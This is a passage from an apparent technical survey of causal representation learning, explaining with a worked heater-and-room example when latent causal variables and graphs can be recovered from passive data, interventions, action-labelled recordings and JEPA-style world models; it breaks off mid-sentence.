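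Outside simulators, pairs like these are rare because nobody can repeat a situation exactly. Sequencing a single cell's RNA destroys the cell, so a laboratory cannot measure the same cell before and after editing a gene. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that video of someone handling objects may come close, but other things also move between frames. Methods that use sequences and actions have a weaker requirement, that untouched variables follow their usual dynamics. Altered photographs are plentiful because a computer can keep everything else fixed, but image editing cannot change most physical causes.

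### Restricting the model instead

If the data are passive and carry no labels or pairs, the remaining option is to assume more about the mixing function or the latent distribution. One such assumption comes from factor analysis, where the mixing is linear. Moran and Aragam call an observed feature an anchor if it depends on only one latent variable. Having at least two anchors for every latent variable removes the rotation problem. Suppose two thermometers respond only to the first heater and two others only to the second. In the rotated coordinates, z1 is (ẑ1 − ẑ2)/√2, so every thermometer would respond to both coordinates and none would be an anchor. Under some further assumptions, the anchors can be identified from the covariances, so they don't have to be known in advance.

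Sparse mixing is a looser version of the same idea, in which one chooses, among the models that fit, the one where each feature depends on few latent variables. Moran and Aragam suggest that sparse factor models often find interpretable groups of genes or other features partly because a sparse model is more likely to contain anchors. The assumption can also mislead. Suppose two heater settings are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the sensors happen to record their sum and difference. The rotated description is then the sparse one, so each sensor is an anchor for a coordinate that corresponds to neither heater, and the error cannot be detected from the data. Pixel-level anchors are also hard to justify in camera images, where lighting and position may affect every pixel.

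Other results restrict the latent distribution. In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva and colleagues (2022) assume that the latent variables form a mixture of normal clusters and that f is piecewise linear, as in many neural networks. Within one linear piece, a mixture of normals remains a mixture of normals, and its density in any small region determines it everywhere. Two models that fit the data can therefore differ only by a linear transformation and a shift. If the variables are also independent within each cluster and the clusters differ enough in their variances, recovery is component-wise. The clusters then serve the same purpose as the weekday and weekend labels, but the model has to infer them, and there must be more than one to avoid the rotation problem.

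Restricting f can also improve a recovery achieved by another method. According to Yao and colleagues, if the true and learned mixing functions are polynomials of the same finite degree, each variable is recovered up to a change of unit and zero point, rather than up to an arbitrary rescaling. Equal steps in the learned temperature then correspond to equal steps in the true one.

Discrete variables avoid the scaling problem. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) studies latent variables with a few possible values, such as whether a student has mastered a skill or whether a patient has a disease. Each observed answer or symptom depends on a limited set of these variables and is independent of the other observations given the latent state. Under these assumptions, except at exceptional parameter values, passive data from a single environment (one fixed set of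 mechanisms) determine the latent distribution and which latent variables affect which observations, up to the order of the latent variables. Because a two-valued variable cannot be stretched as a continuous coordinate can, "disease present" has a fixed meaning, unlike "temperature 2".

The causal graph is harder to recover. The procedure of Zhang and colleagues recovers it up to Markov equivalence, so it cannot distinguish graphs that imply the same conditional independences. With two connected skills, it cannot determine the direction of the arrow between them. The approach suits exams and diagnoses better than heated rooms, because dividing a continuous temperature into "warm" and "cold" would reintroduce an arbitrary threshold.

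### One principle behind many results

Researchers often classify these methods as observational, interventional or counterfactual, after the three kinds of causal question. Yao and colleagues argue that many of them rely on simpler knowledge, namely that certain sets of data share some property of some latent variables. Two views of one scene share those variables' exact values. Two experimental conditions may share the variables' distribution, and the steps of a sequence may share the rule by which the variables follow from the previous state.

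Yao and colleagues' theorem places two constraints on the learned representation. Invariance requires the selected coordinates to have the shared property in all the relevant data sets, and sufficiency requires them to retain all the information about the shared variables. Any smooth encoder that meets both constraints recovers the shared variables as a block. If each variable forms its own block, recovery is component-wise. They derive 30 existing results as special cases of the theorem.

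The proof is short. A solution exists because the inverse of the true mixing function meets both constraints. Invariance excludes all variables outside the block, and sufficiency retains everything inside it. The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the shared property fails to hold as soon as a learned coordinate depends on anything outside the block. Having the same sign would be too weak a property, because if z1 is positive in two data sets, z1 + z2 may be positive in both as well, and the constraint would not rule out z1 + z2. Whether a real data set meets this assumption has to be judged separately for each application.

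The theorem does not require the shared property to have a causal origin. To test this, Yao and colleagues simulated three variables in a chain, z1 → z2 → z3, and replaced the distribution of z2 in a way that makes no causal sense. The new z2 ignored z1, as after a perfect intervention, but z3 still depended on the old z2, so the distributions of z1 and z3 stayed the same. These unchanged distributions were enough for a standard method for interventional data to recover z1 and z3 as a block. The block explained 86% and 87% of their variance, but only 6.5% of the variance of z2.

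Yao and colleagues point out that even after component-wise recovery has succeeded, finding the graph requires either interventions or restrictions on the mechanisms. One such restriction is that each variable is an invertible function of a sum, with one term for its causes and one for its noise. Rescaling a variable preserves this form, so not knowing the scales doesn't matter. Under this restriction, passive data often suffice to determine the direction of an arrow, though not in the example of the heater and the room if the noise is normally distributed. On this account, finding the variables is largely a statistical problem, and causal assumptions are indispensable only for finding the graph. In the paired data of Brehmer and colleagues, the interventions help to find both the variables and the graph, which may be why the two problems are easy to confuse.

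Yao and colleagues list exceptions to the principle: most of the sparsity results, the mixture results, and iVAE-style proofs, which depend on how distributions differ and not on what they share. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for these differences. Its central quantity is log p(z|u) − log p(z|u₀), the same subtraction that removed the unknown stretching in the iVAE proof. Two models that agree on the observed conditions must be related by a transformation of the latent space that preserves all these log-density differences. They agree on an unseen condition exactly when the transformation preserves the difference there too. The framework covers both iVAE and several interventional results, but researchers must still work out how many transformations remain for each class of models.

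### What invariant prediction leaves open

Yao and colleagues also applied their principle to videos of ants from a real experiment on whether a chemical affects grooming. They required a grooming classifier to make equally large errors in every experimental video. With a suitable penalty on differences in error, the average bias in the estimated effect of the chemical fell from 100% of the true effect to 20%. This gain is useful, but it is weak evidence that the network found the true latent variables, because a prediction can be invariant even if the network has not found them.

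*Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) proves that minimising the worst error across environments does not uniquely identify hidden latent variables, even in a favourable case. A visible target Y, such as a heating bill, depends on the latent variables through a mechanism h. The learner has unlimited data from infinitely many environments, where perfect interventions set the latent variables to every possible combination of values. It chooses a representation and a predictor that together minimise the worst error across these environments. If the latent variables were visible, the true mechanism h would be the only solution. When they are hidden, only the combined function from readings to bill is unique, because the predictor can undo any invertible transformation of the representation, just as the mixing function can with passive data.

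Requiring h to be linear hardly helps. Suppose the bill is z1 plus noise. The learned pair (z1, z2 + z1³) predicts it just as well by the same linear rule, although its second coordinate mixes the two variables. One target constrains only one direction in the latent space. At least as many targets as latent variables could constrain every direction, but Bing and colleagues note that the variables are then identifiable by an existing theorem, without using invariance or interventions.

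This is compatible with the theorem of Yao and colleagues, which guarantees recovery only by block. If the bill depends on every latent variable, the block is the whole latent space, and recovering it up to an invertible function rules out no invertible mixing of the variables. Separating them requires several shared properties that hold for different subsets of the variables, or an additional restriction such as sparsity. However, the combined function is enough to predict the bill reliably under new conditions.

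## Recovery from interventions

The paired data of Brehmer and colleagues show the same evening before and after a change. Most experiments yield weaker, unpaired data, with readings from some evenings when a person interfered with the heater and from other evenings when nobody did. Gene-editing laboratories have unpaired data, and so does a robot that learns from its own actions and cannot undo them. Such data can still reveal both the latent variables and the arrows between them, because an intervention changes one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged.

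### The trace of one experiment

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, treat the case in which the mechanisms and the mixing function are all linear. Their argument compares inverse covariance matrices. On ordinary evenings, the heater setting z1 and the room temperature z2 have variances 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1. Written row by row, the covariance matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 2]], and its inverse is

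Θ₀ = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]]

The inverse separates the mechanisms. Read as a quadratic expression in the two variables, it is

2z1² − 2z1z2 + z2² = z1² + (z2 − z1)²

with one square per mechanism. Each square is a squared noise term (e1 = z1 and e2 = z2 − z1), multiplied by one over the variance of that noise. An intervention on one mechanism replaces one square and leaves the other alone.

Suppose the occupant agrees to keep the dial closer to its usual position, so that the variance of the setting falls from 1 to 1/4. The term z1² becomes 4z1², and the inverse covariance changes by

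Θ₁ − Θ₀ = [[3, 0], [0, 0]]

This matrix has rank one, meaning that it involves only one direction, here z1. In another experiment, a blower replaces the room temperature with independent noise of variance 1. Now z2² takes the place of (z2 − z1)², and the change is

Θ₂ − Θ₀ = [[−1, 1], [1, 0]]

This matrix has rank two, because the old square and the new one point in different directions. Squires and colleagues prove more generally that an intervention on a single variable changes the inverse covariance by a matrix of rank one if the variable has no causes and rank two if it has some.

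An analyst sees only the sensors. Let the two readings be x1 = 2z1 + z2 and x2 = z1 + z2, so that z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = 2x2 − x1. Substituting these expressions turns the two changes into

[[3, −3], [−3, 3]] for the dial and [[−3, 4], [4, −5]] for the blower.

The entries are different, but the ranks are still one and two because an invertible linear substitution preserves rank. If there are more sensors than latent variables, the covariance of the readings has no ordinary inverse. A generalized inverse works instead, and its rank equals the number of latent variables.

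The analyst can now find the causes in order. The change in the dial experiment has rank one, so the dial's target has no causes. Written as a quadratic expression, this change is 3(x1 − x2)², so the target is x1 − x2, up to scale. Removing this direction from the blower's matrix leaves a matrix of rank one, so the analyst has already found every cause of the blower's target. With more variables, repeating this step shows which variables are upstream of which.

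So far the analyst knows the room temperature only as z2 + c·z1, where c is unknown. The blower is a perfect intervention, so the true temperature is independent of the heater setting while it runs. Since z2 + c·z1 is independent of the heater setting only if c is zero, c must be zero. This identifies each variable up to scale, which in turn determines the graph and mechanisms.

The method works without a record of which variable each experiment targeted. Except at special parameter values, the inverse covariances of the data under two perfect interventions differ by a matrix of rank one if the interventions target the same variable, and of rank at least two if they target different variables. The method uses only covariances, so the noise can have any distribution.

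### How many experiments are necessary

If the analyst has the dial experiment but not the blower experiment, z1 and z2 − z1 are independent on ordinary evenings and remain so when the variance of z1 falls to 1/4. A model with these two variables and no arrow therefore fits all the data. Squires and colleagues prove that this problem is general. With d latent variables, one perfect intervention on each is enough, but with fewer than d interventions, the data from some models do not even determine which variables are upstream. If the variables were directly visible, the worst case would require d − 1 interventions, only one fewer than when they are hidden.

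The bound is for the worst case and for interventions on one variable at a time. An analyst who has the blower experiment but not the dial experiment does better than the worst case, because a change of rank two shows that the blower's target has a cause, which can only be the other variable. Preliminary calculations by Squires and colleagues suggest that the variables themselves remain ambiguous in this case.

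Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal (2024), in *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants*, extend the result to systems with more latent variables than sensors. One perfect intervention per latent variable is again sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Their method uses cumulants of higher order than the covariance. These are all zero for normal variables, so the method depends on non-normal noise.

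The rank test fails for one common kind of change. Suppose new insulation cuts the variance of e2 from 1 to 1/4 but leaves the heater's effect on the room unchanged. The term (z2 − z1)² becomes 4(z2 − z1)², a change of rank one, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the target has no causes. A model with variables z1 and z2 − z1 and no arrow between them again fits all the data, as it did for the iVAE. Squires and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that an intervention on a variable with causes also changes how it depends on them.

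### Nonlinear mixing

If the sensors respond nonlinearly, the covariances of the readings no longer have a simple relation to those of the latent variables. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, compare whole densities instead. They allow any smooth mixing function that can be inverted, but keep linear mechanisms with normal noise. As in the iVAE proof, subtracting one log-density from another cancels the unknown stretching by the mixing function. For the dial experiment this leaves

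log p₁(x) − log p₀(x) = log 2 − (3/2)·z1²

The left side measures how much more common a reading is with the dial under control than on ordinary evenings, and one can estimate it from the readings alone. The right side depends only on the heater setting. Readings with the same log-ratio therefore have the same heater setting, except possibly for its sign, however the sensors distort it. For the blower, the log-ratio is z1²/2 − z1z2, which depends on both variables.

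These are the same matrices of rank one and rank two, now inside a function of the undistorted variables. Buchholz and colleagues follow them through the causal order to prove that two models which fit the data can differ only by a linear transformation. The linear argument then shows that a perfect intervention on every latent variable determines each one up to its unit of measurement, along with the graph and the intervention targets.

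Buchholz and colleagues also construct counterexamples to show why they need their assumptions. The result fails if the noise can have any distribution. If every intervention changes only the noise of a variable that has causes, every causal graph is compatible with the data. Interventions that hold a variable at one exact value are harmless when the mixing is linear, but can prevent even linear recovery when it is nonlinear.

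The learning method trains a network, whose last layer has the form of the log-ratio, to distinguish experimental readings from ordinary ones. In simulations with ten latent variables, 100 sensors and 10,000 samples per environment, the mean correlation coefficient was 0.98, compared with 0.62 for a standard variational autoencoder. The learned graphs had about 19 arrows and contained 1.6 errors on average. These experiments also shifted the mean of the target variable. The theorem does not require this shift, but training often failed to find the best solution without it.

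### Soft interventions

Many interventions are soft instead of perfect. In *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023) study what can be learned from soft interventions when the mixing function is a polynomial. With such a function, observational data alone are enough to recover the latent variables up to a linear transformation, provided that the variables can take every combination of values in some region. The paper's further results assume at least one soft intervention on each latent variable, with unknown targets.

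One of their counterexamples is the heater model itself. Let one experiment raise the average heater setting by 1, and let another raise the temperature by 1 at every setting. Now describe the room by u1 = z2 − z1 and u2 = z2. Since z2 − z1 is the noise e2, the equations become

u1 = e2

u2 = u1 + e1

In this description, the heater experiment shifts the mechanism of u2, and the temperature experiment shifts the mechanism of u1. The arrow runs from the temperature experiment's target to the heater experiment's target, which is the reverse of the true direction. The model still fits the ordinary data and the data from both experiments exactly.

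The reversal is possible because a linear blend, z2 − z1, hides the heater's effect. Zhang and colleagues assume that no such blend exists, which is often true if the mechanisms are curved. Suppose the temperature is z1² + e2 and an experiment reduces the variance of the heater setting from 1 to 1/4. The average of z2 + c·z1 then falls from 1 to 1/4 whatever c is, so adding a multiple of the setting cannot hide the change. Under this assumption, the analyst looks for a linear blend whose distribution changes only in experiments on one particular variable. That blend must be a variable without causes, and peeling continues from there. This procedure recovers which variables are ancestors of which and groups the experiments by target.

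Recovering the direct arrows requires a further assumption. Suppose the humidity is (z1 + z2)² + e3, so that the heater affects it both directly and through the temperature. If a model uses w = z1 + z2 in place of the temperature, the humidity becomes w² + e3, and the direct arrow from the heater disappears. Zhang and colleagues assume that such coincidences do not occur, which makes the full graph identifiable.

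Even when the full graph is known, soft interventions do not determine each variable individually. The draughty window, for example, halves the heater's effect on the temperature. An analyst who mistakes t = z2 + z1 for the temperature z2 finds t = 2z1 + e2 with the window closed and t = 1.5z1 + e2 with it open. The graph is the same and the fit is just as good, but the heater's effect with the window closed appears to be 2 instead of 1. The analyst could detect the mistake with a blower, because t would still depend on the heater setting while the blower ran.

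This ambiguity does not affect some useful predictions. Both descriptions give the same distribution of readings for an evening with the window open and the heater turned up, even if nobody has ever done both at once. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, one can predict the effects of unseen combinations of interventions from data on single ones.

The model was tested on Perturb-Seq data in which CRISPR had increased the activity of one or two of 105 genes. It was trained on unperturbed cells and cells with one targeted gene, then predicted the outcomes of targeting 112 pairs of genes. The average R² (1 is a perfect prediction) was 0.98 over 5,000 genes and 0.88 over the 20 genes that responded most. For some pairs, the generated cells belonged to the wrong subpopulation, possibly because the two genes did not act additively. The result supports using the model to predict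 the effects of combinations, but it is only indirect evidence that the model's 105 latent variables correspond to real biological programs.

### Mechanisms and mixing of any form

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) places no restrictions on the form of the mechanisms or the mixing function apart from smoothness and invertibility, but it requires two different perfect interventions on each variable.

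The blower shows why a second intervention helps. Comparing the blower experiment with ordinary evenings gave z1²/2 − z1z2, which mixes the two variables because the ordinary temperature depends on the heater. Suppose instead that the blower has two modes, both with variance 1, one with an average temperature of 0 and the other with an average of 1. The log-ratio of the second mode to the first is z2 − 1/2. Everything to do with the heater has cancelled. For two perfect interventions a and b on a variable zᵢ, the general form is

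log p_a(x) − log p_b(x) = log p_a(zᵢ) − log p_b(zᵢ)

The left side can be estimated from readings, and the right side depends on a single latent variable. In a rival model with the same pair of interventions, this quantity must also depend on only one coordinate, which ties that coordinate to zᵢ.

The same fact has a form in terms of scores, where a score is the gradient of a log-density. Differentiating with respect to the readings gives the score-difference equation

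∇log p_a(x) − ∇log p_b(x) = J(x)ᵀ · [s_a(z) − s_b(z)]

Here s_a and s_b are the scores of the latent variables in the two environments, and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the latent variables with respect to the readings. For two perfect interventions on the same variable, the bracket has only one non-zero entry. With the linear sensors used earlier, the left side for the two blower modes is (−1, 2) at every reading, which are the coefficients in z2 = −x1 + 2x2.

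If one of the environments is ordinary data, the bracket can be non-zero for the target and its direct causes. It is (−3z1, 0) for the dial and (z1 − z2, −z1) for the blower, so the positions of the zeros provide the information that the ranks provided in the linear case. Varıcı and colleagues developed score-based methods for linear mixing. According to the comparison in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025), soft interventions on single variables with linear mixing identify the graph up to ancestors for general mechanisms, and the full graph if the mechanisms are sufficiently nonlinear.

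With two perfect interventions per variable, von Kügelgen and colleagues recover the full graph and the variables component-wise. All equivalent models also agree on a measure of how strongly one variable influences another. If there are only two latent variables, ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each are enough, unless the mechanisms before and after the interventions are finely tuned to match.

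The theorem for more variables assumes that the number of latent variables is known and that causal effects along different paths do not cancel exactly. The intervention targets are nominally unknown, but Ng and colleagues point out that the analyst must know which two environments share a target. For interventions on single variables, they prove that this is equivalent to knowing the targets up to the names of the variables.

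In *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, Jiang and Aragam (2023) also avoid parametric assumptions and need at most one unknown intervention per latent variable. They mainly aim to recover the graph rather than the values of the variables, and they rely on structure in the measurements, such as which sensors respond to which latent variables. Camera images may lack such structure, just as they may lack anchors.

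### Environments that change in several places

The cleanest of these experiments are hard to arrange outside a simulator. In winter, people change the heater setting, close the windows and dry their laundry indoors, so several mechanisms change together and no variable is cut off from its causes. Ng and colleagues call environments general if the changes can be soft or perfect, can affect one variable or several, and need not come with information about their targets. Their theorems allow any smooth, invertible mixing, but require each latent variable to be a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, whose spread may also depend on the causes.

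The method starts from the effects, whereas Squires and colleagues start from the causes. Suppose the temperature z2 is g(z1) + e2, where z1 is the heater setting, g is a curved function and e2 is noise with constant variance. The log-density contains the term −(z2 − g(z1))²/2. Differentiating it twice with respect to the temperature gives −1, so differentiating again with respect to either variable gives zero. Differentiating twice with respect to the heater setting and once with respect to the temperature gives g″(z1), which is not zero because g is curved. The zero third derivatives identify the temperature as a variable with no effects. Its causes are the variables that remain dependent on it given all the others. After finding these, the procedure sets the temperature aside and repeats the search among the remaining variables.

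If g is a straight line, g″ is zero and the method cannot tell cause from effect. The theorem therefore does not cover the original heater model, although the rank argument handles it easily. Nonlinearity helps in the mechanisms, even though it caused problems in the mixing function.

Under these conditions the full graph is identifiable, but a learned variable may still be mixed with those of its direct causes that also directly cause all of its effects. In a chain from heater setting to temperature to humidity, the heater setting and the temperature are recovered separately, but the learned humidity may contain some temperature. Ng and colleagues saw this pattern in simulations with three latent variables, the only size they report in their main experiments.

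The main drawback is the number of environments required. Their formula gives a minimum of eight for two connected variables and 14 for a chain of three. For ten variables with arrows between every pair, it gives 284, compared with 20 perfect interventions under the conditions of von Kügelgen and colleagues. The environments must also differ in sufficiently independent ways, so 284 winters in which the same few habits changed in proportion would not be enough.

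Changing several variables at once can also reduce the number of experiments, provided the changes are drastic enough. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) assumes that the observations are linear mixtures of the causal variables and that interventions hold several of these variables constant. Mixing a constant variable with a free one produces a coordinate that varies, so the true coordinates show the most constant values across experiments.

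*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows how few experiments of this kind can suffice. It assumes linear mechanisms, linear mixing and noiseless sensors. Each intervention silences an unknown set of variables by cutting them off from their causes and removing their own noise, so they stay at their average values. With the sensors used earlier, silencing the heater leaves readings that are multiples of (1, 1), and silencing the temperature leaves multiples of (2, 1). These directions are the columns of the mixing matrix.

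With more variables, the readings in each experiment fill a space spanned by the columns of the variables that are still active. Intersecting these spaces over all the experiments in which a given variable is active isolates its column. This works if, for every pair of variables, each is silenced in some experiment where the other is active. Four experiments are enough for six variables if each variable is silent in a different pair of experiments. Ten experiments can cover up to 252 variables if each is silent in a different set of five. The required number of experiments grows like the logarithm of the number of variables, and no method could make it grow more slowly, even if the variables were visible and the targets known.

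This does not contradict the lower bound of one intervention per variable, which applies to experiments on single variables. Lee and colleagues also need ordinary data under two noise conditions, and the ratio of noise variances between the conditions must be different for every variable. Once the mixing matrix is known, these data reveal the graph. The noise terms are the only linear combinations of the variables that are uncorrelated in both conditions, and a noise term such as z2 − z1 shows that z1 causes z2. In the insulation example, the analyst mistook the recovered noise terms for the variables themselves.

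Full silencing is a hard condition to meet. As Moran and Aragam describe, CRISPR can disable a gene, reduce its expression or increase it. Reducing or increasing expression would not generally remove a dimension from the readings, and disabling one gene may not silence a biological program that involves many.

The table below compares the main results. All of them assume a causal graph without loops and a mixing function that stays the same in every environment.

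| Result | Mixing | Mechanisms | Interventions | What is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect per variable | Variables up to scale; full graph |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft per variable, changing the dependence on causes | Graph up to ancestors |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | Linear, normal noise | One perfect per variable | Variables up to scale; full graph |
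| Zhang and colleagues | Polynomial | General, if no linear blend hides an effect | One soft per variable | Graph up to ancestors; full graph with a further assumption |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | General | Two perfect per variable, in known pairs | Variables up to invertible rescaling; full graph |
| Ng and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | Nonlinear, normal noise | Many environments, any targets | Full graph; variables mixed with some direct causes |
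| Lee and colleagues | Linear, no sensor noise | Linear | About log d, silencing several variables each, plus two noise conditions | Variables up to scale; full graph |

### How much data the guarantees require

Every guarantee in the table except that of Lee and colleagues assumes that the distributions are known exactly. When a rank-one matrix is estimated from a finite sample, small errors in every entry almost always make it appear to have full rank. The analyst must therefore choose a threshold below which a direction counts as absent.

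Experiments by Squires and colleagues suggest that recovery from interventions can require a lot of data. They fitted their model to part of a data set of 90,000 lung cancer cells with different mutations of one gene, then simulated new data from the fitted model, so the correct answer was known. The method recovered the model, but they used simulated sample sizes of one million to 100 million because the fitted effects were weaker than those in their purely synthetic tests.

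Lee and colleagues prove bounds on the error. Let n be the total number of samples, p the number of sensors, d the number of latent variables and r the largest number of variables active in any experiment. With high probability, the typical error in a column of the mixing matrix is at most a constant times

√(r·log(pn)/n)

and the method recovers the graph exactly if its weakest arrow has a coefficient larger than a constant times

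√(d²·log(pn)/n)

Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the number of latent variables quadruples the data required, and so does halving the strength of the weakest arrow. An earlier error bound by Acartürk and colleagues, for unknown interventions on single variables, shrinks only as the fourth root of n, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of four.

The constants are unspecified, so a biologist could not use these formulas to work out how many cells to sequence. The constants also grow if the sensors respond to two latent variables in nearly the same way, because the corresponding columns of the mixing matrix are then hard to separate. The bounds assume noiseless sensors, so they cover only the error that comes from having a limited number of samples.

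*Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) allows noisy sensors but assumes that the causal graph and the intervention targets are known. It also requires the columns of the mixing matrix to be perpendicular, which reduces the problem to removing noise from each latent variable. The paper does this with Tweedie's formula, which gives the best estimate of a noisy quantity as the measured value plus the noise variance times the score of the measurements. If the true value and the noise are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, the score at a measurement y is −y/2, and the best estimate is y/2.

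Knowing the graph helps estimate the scores, because environments can share information about every mechanism the interventions left unchanged. Wu and colleagues' method recovered the latent variables more accurately than the alternatives they tested, both on synthetic data and on simulated cells based on a protein-signalling network.

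## Recovery by predicting what happens next

The experiments so far produce a separate batch of readings for each condition. A robot in a kitchen instead produces one long recording, in which every camera image depends on the previous situation and on what the robot has just done. Hyvärinen and Pajunen's impossibility result assumed that the order of the readings carries no information, so it does not cover such recordings.

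Time also makes the causal graph easier to find. If variables affect one another only from one moment to the next, every arrow points forward in time, and the heater setting and the temperature at 8:01 are independent given the full state at 8:00. Anyone who has recovered the variables can then find the arrows with ordinary independence tests. The assumption fails if an effect takes less time than the interval between two images.

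### Knowing what somebody touched

*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) uses recordings in which somebody intervenes from time to time. At each step, the learner receives two successive images and a list of the variables intervened on between them, but not the values of those variables. The interventions may be soft, and a variable may have several dimensions, such as an object's position in space.

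The method, CITRIS, is a variational autoencoder with one group of latent coordinates for each causal variable and one group for everything left over. It predicts a group's next state from the whole previous state and a flag showing whether that group's variable was intervened on. A coordinate that blended the heater setting with the temperature would respond to interventions on both, so neither flag alone would be enough to predict it well.

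To see why the flags matter, suppose a ball drifts across a table, and its two position coordinates follow normal distributions with constant variances. Any two perpendicular axes may describe the motion equally well. Sometimes moving the ball along both axes at once doesn't help, because this singles out neither axis. Lippe and colleagues prove that two variables can be impossible to separate if every intervention targets both of them or neither.

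Even with the flags, CITRIS may recover only part of a variable. In another example, the ball lies in one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the same place in the other box. Its position within the box doesn't change, so CITRIS puts that position in the leftover group. The theorem guarantees recovery only of the part of each variable that responds to its interventions, so what counts as a causal variable depends on what people can change.

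Lippe and colleagues tested CITRIS on rendered videos of a teapot whose position, rotation, colour and lighting influenced one another over time. The best version reached an average R² of 0.98 between learned and true variables, compared with 0.65 for a method that assumes independent factors. In a second test, they trained it on objects of five shapes, and it still reached 0.94 on two shapes left out of this training. The interventions in these videos were perfect and correctly labelled. But CITRIS failed to recover the true factors in the optical experiment of *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025).

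### Actions with unknown targets

A robot has a record of its own movements but usually no list of the variables they affected. *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) needs only the record of movements, but it assumes that each variable has just two mechanisms, one for when the robot interacts with it and one for when it doesn't. The learner has to work out which actions switch which variables between mechanisms.

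Suppose a robot sometimes touches neither of two heaters, sometimes one and sometimes both, and touching a heater raises its average setting from 0 to 1. The average settings are then (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). Each heater has two possible averages, which a single on-off switch can produce. If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the first has averages of 0, 0.71 and 1.41, and the second has averages of −0.71, 0 and 0.71. A single switch cannot produce three averages, so the data rule out the rotated coordinates. The iVAE could not rule them out, because only the averages change.

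In larger systems, the interaction must also either change more than the mean, for example the spread as well, or have an effect that depends on the previous state differently for each variable. A robot arm that knocks into moving objects usually meets the second condition, because the outcome depends on each object's speed and position. In addition, two variables must not always switch together.

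Under these conditions, a few kinds of action can be enough to recover the variables. If the effects of the actions don't depend on the state, the minimum for K variables is log₂ K, rounded down, plus 2 kinds of action. That is four for six variables and five for nine, while a comparable earlier method needed 2K + 1, or 13 and 19. BISCUIT recovered the variables accurately in simulations with these minimum numbers.

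The most realistic test used a simulated kitchen with 18 variables, including whether each burner was on and where the plate was. Each action was recorded only as the position of a pixel on the object the agent used. BISCUIT reached an R² of 0.96, while the three earlier methods reached at most 0.63. BISCUIT had trouble separating the plate from the egg, probably because the agent could hold only one at a time and the two could never occupy the same place.

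Lippe and colleagues also took the learned coordinates for a burner from one image and inserted them into the code for another. The decoder then produced a picture of a raw egg with the stove on, which never occurs in the simulator because the egg there cooks the instant the stove comes on. Such an edit requires more than predicting the recorded scenes well, because it changes one variable while holding its usual effect fixed.

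The theory's main limit is its restriction to two mechanisms. The effect of a push usually depends on its speed and direction, so it can take many values. In a simulation of a three-fingered robot pushing a cube, BISCUIT represented only whether a collision took place, but it still recovered the variables with an R² of 0.97.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

CITRIS and BISCUIT both learn to reconstruct images, which forces a network to use capacity on details that may not matter for any decision. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, does not reconstruct images. Variants of it now learn from images and video and plan robot movements.

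A JEPA consists of an encoder r, which turns an image x into a short list of numbers, and a predictor g, which estimates the encoding of the next image x⁺ after an action a. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, write the basic loss as

‖g(r(x), a) − r(x⁺)‖²

As with the altered photographs, an encoder could make this loss zero by returning the same numbers for every image. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, some JEPAs add a loss term that spreads the encodings out, while others restrict how training updates the encoder.

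To plan, the system encodes the current image and an image of the goal. It then uses the predictor to simulate many action sequences and chooses the one whose final encoding is closest to that of the goal. It needs no pixels after the initial encoding.

Cui and colleagues prove that a low training error is enough for good planning, at least for a version of the loss with a particular spreading term. The chosen plan's probability of reaching the goal is lower than the best possible plan's by at most a constant times the square root of the training error. For longer plans in a deterministic world, this bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. The bound does not depend on what the individual coordinates represent, so successful planning under the training conditions is weak evidence that a model has learned causal variables. Theorems by Richens and Everitt instead concern what agents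 must have learned if they also cope with changed conditions.

### Why prediction removes nonlinear distortion

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, show that LeJEPA, one kind of JEPA, recovers latent variables up to a rotation. LeJEPA trains on pairs of related views, such as successive video frames. One loss term pulls the two encodings together directly, without a predictor, and a second keeps the distribution of all encodings close to independent standard normals.

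Let h(z) be the encoding of an image whose latent state is z, so that h combines the unknown mixing function with the encoder. The objective is to minimise

E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² subject to h(z) ~ N(0, I)

where z and z′ are the latent states behind the two views. In the world that Klindt and colleagues study, the latent variables are independent standard normals, and each moves according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η

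Here η is fresh standard normal noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. Every coordinate of h has variance 1, so the squared distance between the two encodings is 2N minus twice the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate correlations, where N is the number of latent variables. The encoding with the largest sum of correlations therefore gives the smallest distance.

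Nonlinear distortion lowers these correlations. For a single variable with ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 if the encoder returns z itself. If it returns z², the average of z′² for a given z is ρ²z² + 1 − ρ², so the deviation z² − 1 is multiplied on average by ρ², and the correlation is ρ², or 0.81. If it returns the cubic z³ − 3z, the correlation is ρ³, or about 0.73.

Any encoding can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, using a set of functions known as Hermite polynomials. If these parts account for shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on of the variance, the correlation is

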